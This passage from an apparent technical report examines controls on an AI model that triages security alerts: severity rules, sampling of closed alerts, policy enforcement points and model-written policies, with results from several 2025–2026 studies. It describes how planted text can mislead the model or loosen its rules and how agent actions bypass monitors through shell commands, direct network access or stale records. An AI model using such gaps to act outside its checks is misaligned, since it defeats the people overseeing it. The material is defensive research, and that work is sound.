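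A third measure forbids closure above a given severity, and Canale tested a rule of this kind. His software keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each person, machine or program. In its basic form, a new signal of weight *w* changes the score as follows:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go directly to an analyst, bypassing the model. The model may close other alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those 127 reached analysts regardless of the model's conclusion. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of them and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it missed four attacks in three further periods.

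Part of this success came from better detection before alerts reached the model. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. The overlapping alerts also helped against cover stories. An attacker who targeted seven of the exposed attacks got two alerts closed but did not completely hide any attack.

In Canale's design, the risk score halves every six hours, so an attacker might stay below the threshold by waiting between actions. Two signals of weight 0.7 in quick succession give a score of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which goes to an analyst. If the second signal arrives six hours after the first, the score has fallen to 0.35 and rises only to 1 − 0.65 × 0.3 ≈ 0.81, so the model may close the alert.

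The confidence requirement is even weaker, because the model supplies its own confidence score. Canale's own trained models gave every answer a score of 0.9, so the requirement never blocked anything. One of them lost 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it.

Finally, the SOC can keep closures reversible. The software could reopen a closed alert whenever a new one concerns the same machine or account, and analysts can already change the verdict of Microsoft's agent afterwards. But reopening an alert does not reverse what an intruder did in the meantime, such as copying data.

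### What counts as good evidence

Supporters of judgement answer that these rules only move the difficulty, because someone must still decide whether the evidence is good enough, which is what the assistant was already doing.

A rule can check that the ticket in Canale's example exists, that someone other than the requester approved it, and that it names this machine and tonight's date. An intruder with a stolen account could cite a real ticket that passes all these tests. Deciding whether an urgent repair to a payment program would involve attaching a debugger to the login service requires engineering judgment, because no field in the ticket contains that information.

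Empty searches raise the same problem. In the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared, 1,148 closures followed investigations in which no search returned anything, and 211 of them (18%) were wrong. Attacks also made up 18% of all alerts in the test. An alert closed after such an investigation was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random, so the empty searches were almost no evidence that the alert was harmless.

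A SOC could ban closing alerts after only empty searches, but this would also have blocked 937 correct closures. AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, instead requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation "sufficiently complete" to justify closure, but a language model decides whether the investigation is sufficiently complete. AIDA made an average of 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

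In one case, the first agent suspected an attack because one mailbox had seven successful logins in three minutes. The judging model rightly closed the alert because the logins came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. In another case, the assistant searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attack. The search returned only the original alert, and all three reasoning agents wrongly accepted that as enough.

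Three of the 225 attack alerts came from log lines that were identical to lines from harmless activity except for the time and process number. AIDA missed all three. A rule would have needed information beyond those lines to distinguish the attack from the harmless activity.

Both sides' methods are still needed. A severity rule prevents the model from handling the most suspicious alerts, but most alerts are less suspicious, and someone has to interpret them.

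### Checks that the assistant does not run

A SOC can test a conclusion by a route that does not pass through the assistant. One way is to run fixed detection rules again before a closure takes effect. For FIN-22, the software could search the original logs for three things:

- another connection to the suspicious address since the alert
- a program that now starts automatically on the machine
- other machines that have contacted the same address

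If one of these searches found a match, the alert would stay open until an analyst reviewed it. The assistant neither chooses the searches nor summarises the results, so text planted to mislead it cannot change either. The searches have to differ from the rule that raised the alert, which would only match again. They are also worth repeating when the SOC learns of a new attack method, since an alert that looked harmless earlier may match a newly written rule.

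Fixed checks can find what other methods miss. In Canale's simulation, every detection method that kept false alarms manageable missed bulk theft that appeared in only one log. He then added a check that compared how much each account read with what was normal at that hour, and it found 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false positives. However, he wrote the check after noticing the gap, so the result doesn't show whether a check can catch attacks its author hadn't anticipated. Rerunning tuned rules mostly protects against familiar attacks. His found 85% of attacks of the types he knew about when he tuned them, but only 22% of those from ten types he added later.

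Another method compares the conclusion with a second source of data. If the assistant concludes from the web proxy's log that FIN-22 contacted the address once, the firewall's traffic record should agree. The two sources have to be independent. A SIEM dashboard built from the proxy's log, for example, would repeat whatever the proxy recorded. An intruder with full control of FIN-22 might also stop the security software on that machine from reporting, but would find it harder to reach a sensor elsewhere on the network.

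Canale's results suggest that links between sources help detection considerably. In simulated attacks that crossed several systems, his software found 81% when it could pass suspicion between linked accounts or machines and 62% when it could not, with the same signals and the same limit on false positives. These are best-case figures, because every simulated system kept complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with no second source for comparison, his methods detected the test intruders within that limit only once.

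### Sampling closed alerts

Reviewers can also re-examine some of the alerts that the assistant has closed. Suppose it closes 1,000 alerts in a day, five of them wrongly, and reviewers check 10% at random. Each wrong closure has a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they examine. If they recognised only 80%, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. The sample contains an average of 0.5 wrong closures, so most of the errors usually remain even when reviewers catch one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, reviewers would need to check about 45% of all closures, even if they recognised every error. Inspection guidelines published by FAO, the United Nations food agency, likewise state that no sampling plan can ensure that every item in a lot of food conforms.

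Reviewers can do better with the same effort if they know where errors are likely. Suppose the SOC sorts the 1,000 closures into a high-risk group of 100 and a low-risk group of 900. Reviewers check 60 from the first group and 40 from the second, which is still 100 in total. A wrong closure then escapes with a probability of 0.4 in the high-risk group and about 0.956 in the low-risk group. If *k* of the five errors are in the high-risk group, the chance of catching at least one is:

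1 − 0.4^*k* × 0.956^(5 − *k*)

| Wrong closures in the high-risk group | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 98% |
| 2 of 5 | 86% |
| 1 of 5 | 67% |
| 0 of 5 | 20% |
| Random sample of the same size | 41% |

Sorting by risk helps if it puts even one of the five errors in the high-risk group, but it does worse than chance if it puts none there. An attacker would try to keep every error out of that group, so the sorting should not use the assistant's confidence or anything else that planted text can influence. Better criteria include how critical the machine is, whether the assistant's searches came back empty, and whether its reason for closing depends on a field that outsiders can write to. The 40 checks in the low-risk group should stay random, because they are the only way to learn that the sorting has failed.

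Random samples also let a SOC test a vendor's claims. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) provides plans for checking whether a set of items meets a declared quality level. Most of these plans keep the risk of rejecting a correct declaration to 5% or less. But checking very low error rates requires large samples. AIDA wrongly closed seven of about 1,017 alerts, and a 10% random sample of those closures would have had about a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven.

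Finding one error helps more when the errors share a cause. If a reviewer finds that the assistant closed an alert because of an "approved security test" that nobody approved, the SOC can search every other closure for the same phrase and may find the remaining four within minutes. That search would fail if the attacker wrote a different cover story for each machine, but searching for every closure that cites a test missing from the register would still work.

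## Do the controls see every action?

A policy guarantees nothing about actions that bypass it. A rule on `send_report` can keep the case notes from an attacker only if the assistant has no other way to send them. Checking every request was one of the reference monitor's three requirements, and most formal guarantees assume that this happens. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to one another, excludes direct tool access from its guarantees.

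### Where coverage can be incomplete

A designer should look for six faults and close each of them:

- A general shell tool hides many kinds of action behind one name. Where the SOC can't replace it with narrower tools, it needs a check on what each command does.
- A helper agent takes over part of the assistant's task. If it has its own connection to the tools, the assistant's rules don't apply to it. Fatouros and colleagues avoid this by having the core of their runtime make every check, for helper agents and extensions alike.
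- Direct network access lets a program on the assistant's machine contact the EDR platform or the internet by itself. A firewall should block every outgoing connection from that machine except the ones the design needs.
- Credentials left in a settings file or environment variable let any program that finds them act without a check. The SOC should revoke such keys and issue new ones to the enforcement point alone.
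- A new tool server, a program that offers tools to the harness, may arrive after the SOC has written its rules. In the system that *AEGIS* (2026) describes, a request to a tool with no stored description counts as "out of scope" for the policy. Denying by default closes this gap.
- An approved tool can do more than its description states. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and their monitor let through a deletion that nobody had declared. The SOC should run each tool on test data and record everything it changes.

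### What guardscope measured

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how many of an agent's actions real controls check. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call, a new process or a scheduled job. It compares eight designs, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Their software analyses a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then runs a fixed script of 15 actions and compares the control's log with the record from a separate sensor in the kernel. An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, prevented if something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks it, and bypassed if neither happens.

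Seven of the 15 scripted actions are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start processes, open network connections or access credentials. No language model is involved, so every run is the same. A harness called Pi carried out the actions in all the main runs. A second harness, OpenClaw, was tried in one design and gave identical counts.

| Where the control sits | Control tested | Paths it should check | Result for the 15 actions |
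|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool calls sent over the web protocol HTTP | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit; agentgateway | 1 of 15 | Only HTTP tool calls checked |
| Same gateway, direct network access blocked | Microsoft's toolkit | 1 of 15 | HTTP tool calls checked, 2 actions prevented |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | Microsoft's toolkit | 3 of 15 | 7 checked, 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
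| Harness permissions | Pi | 5 of 15 | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
| Harness permissions plus gateway | Pi and Microsoft's toolkit | 5 of 15 | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Pi | 5 of 15 | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
| Kernel | ActPlane | 13 of 15 | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |

Adding a gateway to the harness's own permissions did not increase the number of checked actions, because both controls check the same seven tool calls. ActPlane missed all seven of those calls but checked seven of the other eight actions. The eighth was a network message of a type it does not monitor. Going by these counts, ActPlane and the harness permissions would together check 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination.

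A kernel control also has less information. It receives a file path or a network address but not the name of the tool or the session, so it could not apply a rule that allows isolation only while a case is open.

Toyoda and colleagues used only documentation to group CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE with the policy engines inside the harness. Controls of this kind should check five of the 15 paths, so the three systems' guarantees depend on the SOC closing the other ten.

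Toyoda and colleagues chose the mix of actions, so their result of eight unchecked actions out of 15 does not show how often real assistants escape their controls. The actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the team's conclusions about the other 11 rest on analysis of the designs. A bad rule may also give a checked action the wrong verdict. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the team tried, so a routine system update could stop a kernel control from loading.

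### Typed file tools and shell commands

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) explains why shell commands are hard to check. In its example, an agent is allowed to upload status reports to an outside website, but not the company's server inventory. The agent uploads `report.txt`, copies the inventory over that file, and uploads `report.txt` again. The second upload leaks the inventory, even though the request is identical to the first.

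With typed file tools, the agent copies a file through a `CopyFile` request, which has separate fields for the source and the destination. A rule can forbid uploading any file that the agent copied from the inventory and has not rewritten since. Sistla and colleagues write this rule in Dogwood, an AWS language that extends Cedar with conditions on past events. The rule is exact because the fields record which file was copied where.

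With a shell tool, the same step is a line of text, `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`. A Dogwood rule about past events can match that text but not the command's effect, so a differently worded command that makes the same copy does not trigger the rule. A broader rule that blocks any upload after the agent has read the inventory would catch more leaks but also stop harmless reports.

By default, the typed rule looks back at most 24 hours. It also covers only a single copy, so a copy made through an intermediate file needs a second rule. Labels handle intermediate files because every copy inherits its source's label.

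Tether, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, brings labels to shell commands by observing what each command does:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, while a proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file.
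3. It checks those actions and the labels of the files against the policy.
4. It keeps the changes and releases the network requests if the policy allows every action. Otherwise it discards them.

This is still an approximation, but a cautious one. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if it didn't. A search through the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether blocks later actions unrelated to them.

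Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code's model-based monitor, Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the team gave Auto Mode Tether's policy in writing, it caught fewer attacks (89.2%) but also wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%).

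Tether's perfect score excludes runs with background processes, database queries or harm that only the content reveals. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it might do worse on new ones. Excluding database queries is a serious limit for a SOC, because searching a SIEM usually means querying a database. Tether can block database connections, but it can't yet track the data that passes through them.

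### What formal verification proves

A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property in every possible case. Sistla and colleagues use Lean to prove statements of this form about their policy Π, where *S*₀ is the starting state and *a*₁ … *a*ₙ are the actions:

for every sequence *a*₁ … *a*ₙ, the state that Π reaches from *S*₀ is not a forbidden state

They prove seven such properties. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no sequence of allowed actions brings any data labelled secret into the text it works with. The proof is by induction. The starting state is safe, and no single allowed action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, so the property holds however long an attacker keeps trying.

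However, the actions in the theorem are Tether's 11 abstract ones, and nobody has proved that Tether translates system calls into them correctly. The team tested this step by generating chains of file operations with known answers, carrying them out with randomly chosen commands and comparing the results. They also had a language model attack the system, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. One fault it exploited was Tether's failure to track hard links (second names for the same file), which the proofs could not have revealed.

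The theorem also depends on people labeling the right files as secret. The test policy allows any action that no rule mentions, and the evaluation counted a run as allowed if tracing timed out. A SOC should instead block actions that change the network or send data out if no rule mentions them or if tracing times out.

Agenra, the system that Shivakumar and colleagues built, covers rules about a whole task. In their main example, an agent takes the public fields from a private report, looks up Alice's address in a directory and sends her the result once. They prove, with parts of the argument checked in Lean, that every message the system sends meets four conditions:

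- Its text has the label "public" and came from `Sanitize`, the tool that selects the public fields.
- It goes to the address that the designated directory lookup returned.
- It uses up an approval for that exact message.
- It is the only attempt during the task, even if the attempt fails.

The proof assumes that `Sanitize` removes the private fields, that the directory is correct and that messages have no other way out. It also assumes that the Python code that translates the policy and calls the tools works correctly. Agenra does not isolate arbitrary Python code running in its own process, so an assistant that can run scripts would have to run them outside that process.

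The first version of the policy required the message's text to be public but had no rule about where it came from, so public text from an unrelated source could pass. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls captured in trials with language models, this policy allowed five that should have failed, while their simpler, handwritten guard allowed none. The engine had applied its rules correctly, and they attribute the errors to the missing rule.

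With an added rule about the text's origin, Agenra refused all five calls and still allowed every legitimate order of steps. But an agent could run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send Alice the result, and it took one more rule to prevent this.

Changing an existing rule can also create a gap. Suppose one permission lets the assistant isolate FIN-23 once, a second lets it isolate FIN-22 once, and the engine uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either machine. If the assistant isolates FIN-22 first, it uses up the widened permission. The engine would then refuse to isolate FIN-23 but allow a second isolation of FIN-22 under the second permission.

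Agenra can check whether a change keeps existing work possible. In a set of 51 changes that the team wrote, it approved the 21 that kept existing work possible and no others. An approved change may still allow something new and harmful, so safety needs a separate check.

### Outages and overrides

If the enforcement point can't reach the policy service, it can fail closed by refusing requests or fail open by allowing them. TapPass, a small vendor, documents a product that fails closed. Its access tokens last five minutes, so if the connection that renews them stops, the agent soon can no longer act. TruthVouch, another small vendor, describes a middle option in *sentinel policy sync*. Its product keeps enforcing the last policy it received and warns the user after seven days. A rule written during the outage would not apply until the connection returned.

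A SOC should make isolation and export fail closed, since an intruder could otherwise disable the rules by taking the policy service offline. The assistant can't isolate machines during such an outage, so analysts need a way to reach the EDR console that doesn't depend on the policy service. Log searches could continue under the last known policy, though a user might keep access that the SOC has just withdrawn.

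Overrides also need care. In Azure SRE Agent, a customer's hook can allow a call that the policy forbids. In Agenra, approval is only an additional condition, so a reviewer who approves sending the private report cannot override the rule on public text. For exceptions written into the policy itself, *NovaFabric* (2026) requires a designated checker to approve any proposed relaxation of a protection.

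### Records that are out of date

A correct rule can give the wrong answer if its facts are out of date. Suppose the asset register copies its records from the IT department's system every hour, and the enforcement point caches each record for 60 minutes after looking it up. SRV-7 is an ordinary Tier 2 server until the IT department makes it a domain controller.

| Time | Event | Tier the rules use |
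|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The register copies the IT department's records | 2 |
| 09:01 | The IT department moves SRV-7 to Tier 0 | 2 |
| 09:59 | The enforcement point looks up SRV-7 and stores the answer | 2 |
| 10:00 | The register copies the records again and now lists Tier 0 | 2 |
| 10:59 | The stored answer expires and the enforcement point looks again | 0 |

For 118 minutes, the rule that protects Tier 0 would have let the assistant isolate a domain controller. In general, the delay can approach the sum of the two intervals, and each additional copy in the chain adds its own delay.

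Hourly updates are common enough to make this realistic. According to Trellix's *The agent-server communication interval*, machines running Trellix endpoint software report their properties and collect new policies every 60 minutes by default. Some records can stay out of date for much longer. According to Palo Alto Networks' *asset inventory overview*, a machine still counts as "Active" for up to three days after it stops reporting.

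Stored decisions can be as misleading as stored facts. Ping Identity's *Web Agents* warns that when its software reuses an earlier decision, conditions that depend on changing attributes "may not be enforced". *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system in which a language model judges access requests and can extend an approval for one file to the folder above it. This reduces calls to the model, but a mistaken approval then covers everything in the folder that has no stored refusal.

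Several designs limit how long old information lasts. *RTS-ABAC* (2026), written for electricity substations, keeps a decision valid only as long as the shortest-lived fact behind it. If the tier is valid for 60 minutes and the case status for five, the decision expires after five. *REGAL* (2026) sets storage times by how quickly each kind of data changes. In *ARACDE* (2026), any change to a policy or record clears the stored decisions in every connected database. In the SRV-7 example, clearing stored decisions would remove the delay at the enforcement point, but the register could still take up to an hour to receive the change. For disruptive actions, the enforcement point should therefore query the IT department's system directly.

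Even fresh facts can change between the check and the action. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two operations that run at the same time after an agent has spent nine credits. Each check is correct by itself, but both operations go through and bring spending to 11, which is over the limit. Facts have longer to change when a request waits for a person's approval, which is another reason to check them again before the approved request runs.

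Controls need accurate data as much as recent data. In *RuralShield* (2026), a security triage system for healthcare, protection decisions depend on the identifiers and tags of cloud resources, so a wrong tag can remove a resource's protection. In the tests, the AI deployment could change only one disposable cloud function, which limited the possible damage.

### Tests an operator can run

The operator can begin by listing every path through which the assistant can affect something and noting which component checks or blocks each one. Guardscope's 15 paths are a useful starting point, though the list may not be complete. The SOC should add a check or block to any path that has neither, or remove the path.

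The operator should then send requests that the controls must refuse. Each guardscope run starts with one such request and continues only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. A control may be running without enforcing anything. With decoy machines and an outside mailbox of its own, a SOC could try to:

- isolate a decoy that the register places in Tier 0
- isolate a decoy that is missing from the register
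- send a harmless report to the outside mailbox, first with `send_report` and then directly from the assistant's machine
- call a newly added tool that has no rule
- use the same approval twice
- isolate an ordinary decoy while the policy service is off

After each refusal, the operator should confirm at the target that nothing happened. To measure how out of date the records get, the operator can move a decoy to Tier 0 and repeat an isolation request every few minutes until the controls refuse it. A SOC should repeat all these tests after any change to the tools, the rules or the operating system.

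The results are only as reliable as the log. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a model for controlling agents, which includes a tamper-evident log. NovaFabric uses a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so a copy should go to a separate system.

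NovaFabric sends its log to a SIEM, and *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that exports its decisions to security tools as records those tools cannot change. A SOC assistant works in the SIEM, so its account must not be able to edit or delete these entries. The assistant should also treat their contents as untrusted, because a refused request may contain text that an attacker planted.

An action that bypasses the enforcement point leaves no entry in its log. To find such actions, the SOC can compare the log with an independent record, such as the EDR platform's list of isolated machines or the firewall's list of connections from the assistant's machine. If a machine was isolated and the log contains no decision about it, either a person isolated it from the console or the assistant has a path that bypasses the enforcement point.

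## What do the controls cost?

A control that checks every action will sometimes refuse a legitimate task. It also adds time, and its rules take labour to write and maintain. A SOC can often reduce one of these three problems by accepting more of another. For example, having a language model write the rules saves labour but adds time. Critics say strict controls remove the speed and flexibility that a SOC buys an assistant for. Defenders reply that most useful work needs few permissions, so tight limits rarely get in the way.

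The argument for having a model write the policies is that the right permissions depend on the task. For example, an agent should send a report to a supplier when an analyst has asked for it, but not during routine triage. A fixed rule that can't check the task must either allow this in both cases or forbid it in both. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) therefore proposed generating a new policy for each request, using only trusted information.

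### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes such a policy and revises it as the work goes on:

1. A language model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules on which tools the assistant may use and with which arguments.
2. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules and refuses anything they do not allow. The assistant receives the reason and can try something else.
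3. After each call, the model decides whether the rules may need updating. It does not receive the tool's result for this decision, but it does receive it if it goes on to write an update.
4. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be true, compares the old and new rules.

If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when:

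A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

Any other update needs approval, even one that removes one permission and adds another. Suppose the assistant may send a report on FIN-22 to any colleague, and then finds out who owns the case. An update that restricts the recipient to that person takes effect automatically. If the planted sentence leads the model to add an outside address, the solver detects the new permission and holds the update for approval.

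Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. It reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. In an earlier version of the paper, which gives exact completion rates, agents completed 74 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with Progent and 77 without it. On ASB, they completed 71.0% with Progent and 72.5% without it. Attack success in that version fell from 41.2% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 70.4% to 7.4% on ASB.

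These results give some support to the defenders' claim. In the current version, the initial rules alone cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks to 2.5%, and only 6% of later updates involved a request for more permissions. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) also found that a model-written list of allowed tools provided much of the benefit of a more elaborate system. But some work needs permissions that nobody could foresee. In the earlier version, Progent completed 90% of tasks in the Slack messaging program with updates and only 62% without them.

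### Sapien

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google, keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. That model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, and it writes the policy before the assistant retrieves anything, so a sentence in a log can't change the assistant's rules.

To be useful, such a policy has to refer to facts that the assistant has not yet found. Sapien's policies do this by describing permitted sequences of calls. Suppose an analyst asks the assistant to find the outside address that FIN-22 contacted and block it. The policy might be:

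```
(search_logs(host="FIN-22")@logs)+ . block_address(address=PREDICATE(in_logs))
```

The `+` allows one or more searches, `@logs` stores their results, and the dot means "then". `in_logs` is a short Python function that checks whether the proposed address appears in those results as an outside destination. The assistant may block one such address and do nothing else. An intruder could still make FIN-22 connect to the company's payroll provider, which would put the provider's address in the logs.

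If a request refers to another document, such as "follow the steps in this playbook", the policy contains a gap that the model fills after the assistant fetches the document. This is safe only if attackers can't write to the document. A playbook that only senior staff can edit is a safer source than case notes with pasted log entries. For questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a file, Sapien can ask a language model for a yes or no, and a wrong "yes" can't remove the other limits.

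Sapien returns refusals to the assistant rather than the user, because asking the user each time would make the user do the enforcing. The refusal message identifies the argument that failed and includes the code of the test.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and over 600 tools. They used four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the assistant and could fool every yes-or-no check. They then analyzed whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal, rather than running attacks.

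| Result | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, no policy | Baseline | 45 of 80 runs |
| Ordinary tasks, Sapien | 1 to 5 fewer of 97, depending on the model | 43 of 80 runs |
| Attacks ruled out by a list of allowed tools | 82.7–86.8% | 32.4% |
| Attacks ruled out by Sapien | 93.2–95.2% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon attack figures come from all 108 tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the completion figures from 20 tasks with each of the four models.

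A simple tool list did much worse on Toolathlon because the attackers' goals there used tools that the task needed. A SOC has the same problem, since it wants the assistant to use tools such as `isolate_host` and `send_report`. Over 80% of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a file the assistant was allowed to write.

Returning refusals to the assistant worked well on the long tasks, where it resolved 84% of them within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the one action that would have completed the task. If the rules wrongly block the isolation of FIN-22, the assistant has no other way to isolate it, so a SOC should send such refusals to an analyst as well as to the assistant.

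### Does a model-written policy bring judgement back?

Supporters of fixed rules can object that these designs use one language model to restrain another. Tiffany and colleagues answer that the policy writer has a narrower task and receives no hostile text. This answers the attack on FIN-22 well, but the policy writer can still make mistakes. In one of their tests, a rule named the wrong parameter and left the real one unrestricted. Another rule required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury", so it blocked legitimate work.

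The answer also depends on a trusted request, but work in a SOC often starts with an alert. If the policy writer received the whole alert, it would receive the user-agent string too. The SOC could instead use one fixed request for each type of alert and insert only the machine's name from a trusted record. A colleague could then review the resulting policy once and reuse it as a fixed policy drafted by a model.

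Progent is more exposed because its policy writer receives tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results could lead the policy writer to loosen the rules when it updates them. In an earlier version of Progent, updates by the open model Llama 3.3 raised attack success on banking tasks from 2.1% to 31.9%. Shi and colleagues now report attack success rates below 5% with every policy model they tested.

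The solver detects any attempt to add permissions, but someone must then decide whether to allow it. In the main test, the software approved every request to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked none of them and the 1.0% rate depended on the rules the model wrote. With manual approval the rate was 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the user would recognise and reject malicious additions.

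Removing a permission can also do harm in a SOC. Planted text could cause Progent's policy writer to treat FIN-22 as no longer needing isolation and remove the permission to isolate it. The solver would accept the narrower rules automatically, and the assistant could not isolate the machine until someone approved restoring the permission.

### Holding an action instead of refusing it

Much of the lost work comes from refusing actions that the rules do not clearly allow. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative, a monitor that runs an agent in a virtual machine and holds doubtful effects while the agent keeps working. The monitor applies file changes to a copy that only the agent can use and delays outgoing requests. A language model or a person later releases or discards each effect, using the agent's subsequent actions as extra evidence.

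On AgentDojo, a strict version that refused every doubtful effect completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding doubtful effects instead of refusing them raised this to 85.1%, about the same as the 82.7% without any defence, and did not measurably increase attack success. A SOC could hold an outgoing report or an alert closure while the investigation continued, but holding a machine's isolation would leave it connected in the meantime.

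Refusals can also help agents complete tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks could raise task success by blocking errors the agent could not recover from. Guard models, like fixed rules, can interfere with useful work. In *CT0* (2026), one guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64 but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. Another guard stopped more attacks, and 22 tasks were still completed.

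### Comparing completed work

Other teams have rerun some of these systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested Progent and CaMeL, which plans before it processes untrusted text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested both against planted text that targets the agent's beliefs in several ways and is also meant to redirect its task. A dash means the comparison lacks a matching figure.

| System and source | Test | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with control | Attack success, without → with control |
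|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues, earlier version | AgentDojo | 79.4% → 76.3% | 41.2% → 2.2% |
| Progent, *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | – → 60.8% | – → 3.8% |
| Progent, *Beyond Instruction Override* | Attacks on beliefs | – → 74.9% | 17.0% → 15.4% |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | – → 29.9% | – → 0% |
| CaMeL, *Beyond Instruction Override* | Attacks on beliefs | – → 13.3% | 17.0% → 1.3% |
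| Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues | Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 56% → 54% | Analysis only: 15–38% still possible |
| KAIROS, Hempel and colleagues | AgentDojo | 82.7% → 85.1% | 47.0% → 2.7% |
| FORGE with its own policy | AgentDojo | 83.7% → 62.5% | 14.1% → 0.9% |
| LEANGUARD with explanations | Customer service | 72.7% → 70.9% | – |
| Agent-Lock | 50 SOC incidents | 98% → 94% | 22% → 0% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the systems. Without any control, attack success on AgentDojo ranges from 14.1% to 47.0%, because the teams used different models, attacks and settings. Sapien's figure in the last column counts attacks that its policies would permit, while the other figures count attacks or violations that occurred. The choice of model alone can greatly change task completion. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DRIFT, another defence with model-written rules, completed 66.7% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash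 and 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

Comparisons within one source are more reliable than comparisons across sources. *SecureClaw*, *Beyond Instruction Override* and *AutoDojo* all found that CaMeL stopped more attacks than Progent but completed far fewer tasks. *Beyond Instruction Override* also shows that Progent's low attack rate does not hold for every kind of attack.

Only Agent-Lock's row comes from security work, and that test was small. AgentDojo's tasks mostly take fewer than five turns and begin with a clear request from a person. A SOC investigation begins with an alert and is harder to plan, so rules written in advance may block more of it. But an assistant that only searches and reports needs few permissions, so the controls might reduce its task completion less. A SOC would have to measure completion on its own past cases.

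### Milliseconds and minutes

Fixed checks are fast. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds on a cloud server, excluding network time, close to Agent-Lock's 54. Twenty such checks would add about one second to an investigation. Having language models judge every request is much slower. In three trials on a testbed, the models in *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) took between 46 and 134 seconds per request. Even at the fastest speed, 20 requests would take about 15 minutes.

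Sapien's fixed checks take less than a millisecond, but writing a policy takes 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, depending on the model. Google's triage agent averages 60 seconds per investigation, so writing a policy for each alert could more than double that time. Reusing a reviewed policy for each alert type would avoid most of the delay. On Toolathlon's longer tasks, Sapien raised the average time by 24%, from 548 to 679 seconds.

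Many uses can tolerate the added delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that developers most often set the maximum acceptable response time on the order of minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests a fast route for known safe calls and a slower one for unusual or risky calls. It warns that an attacker could overload the slow route by triggering borderline requests.

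### Keeping the rules current

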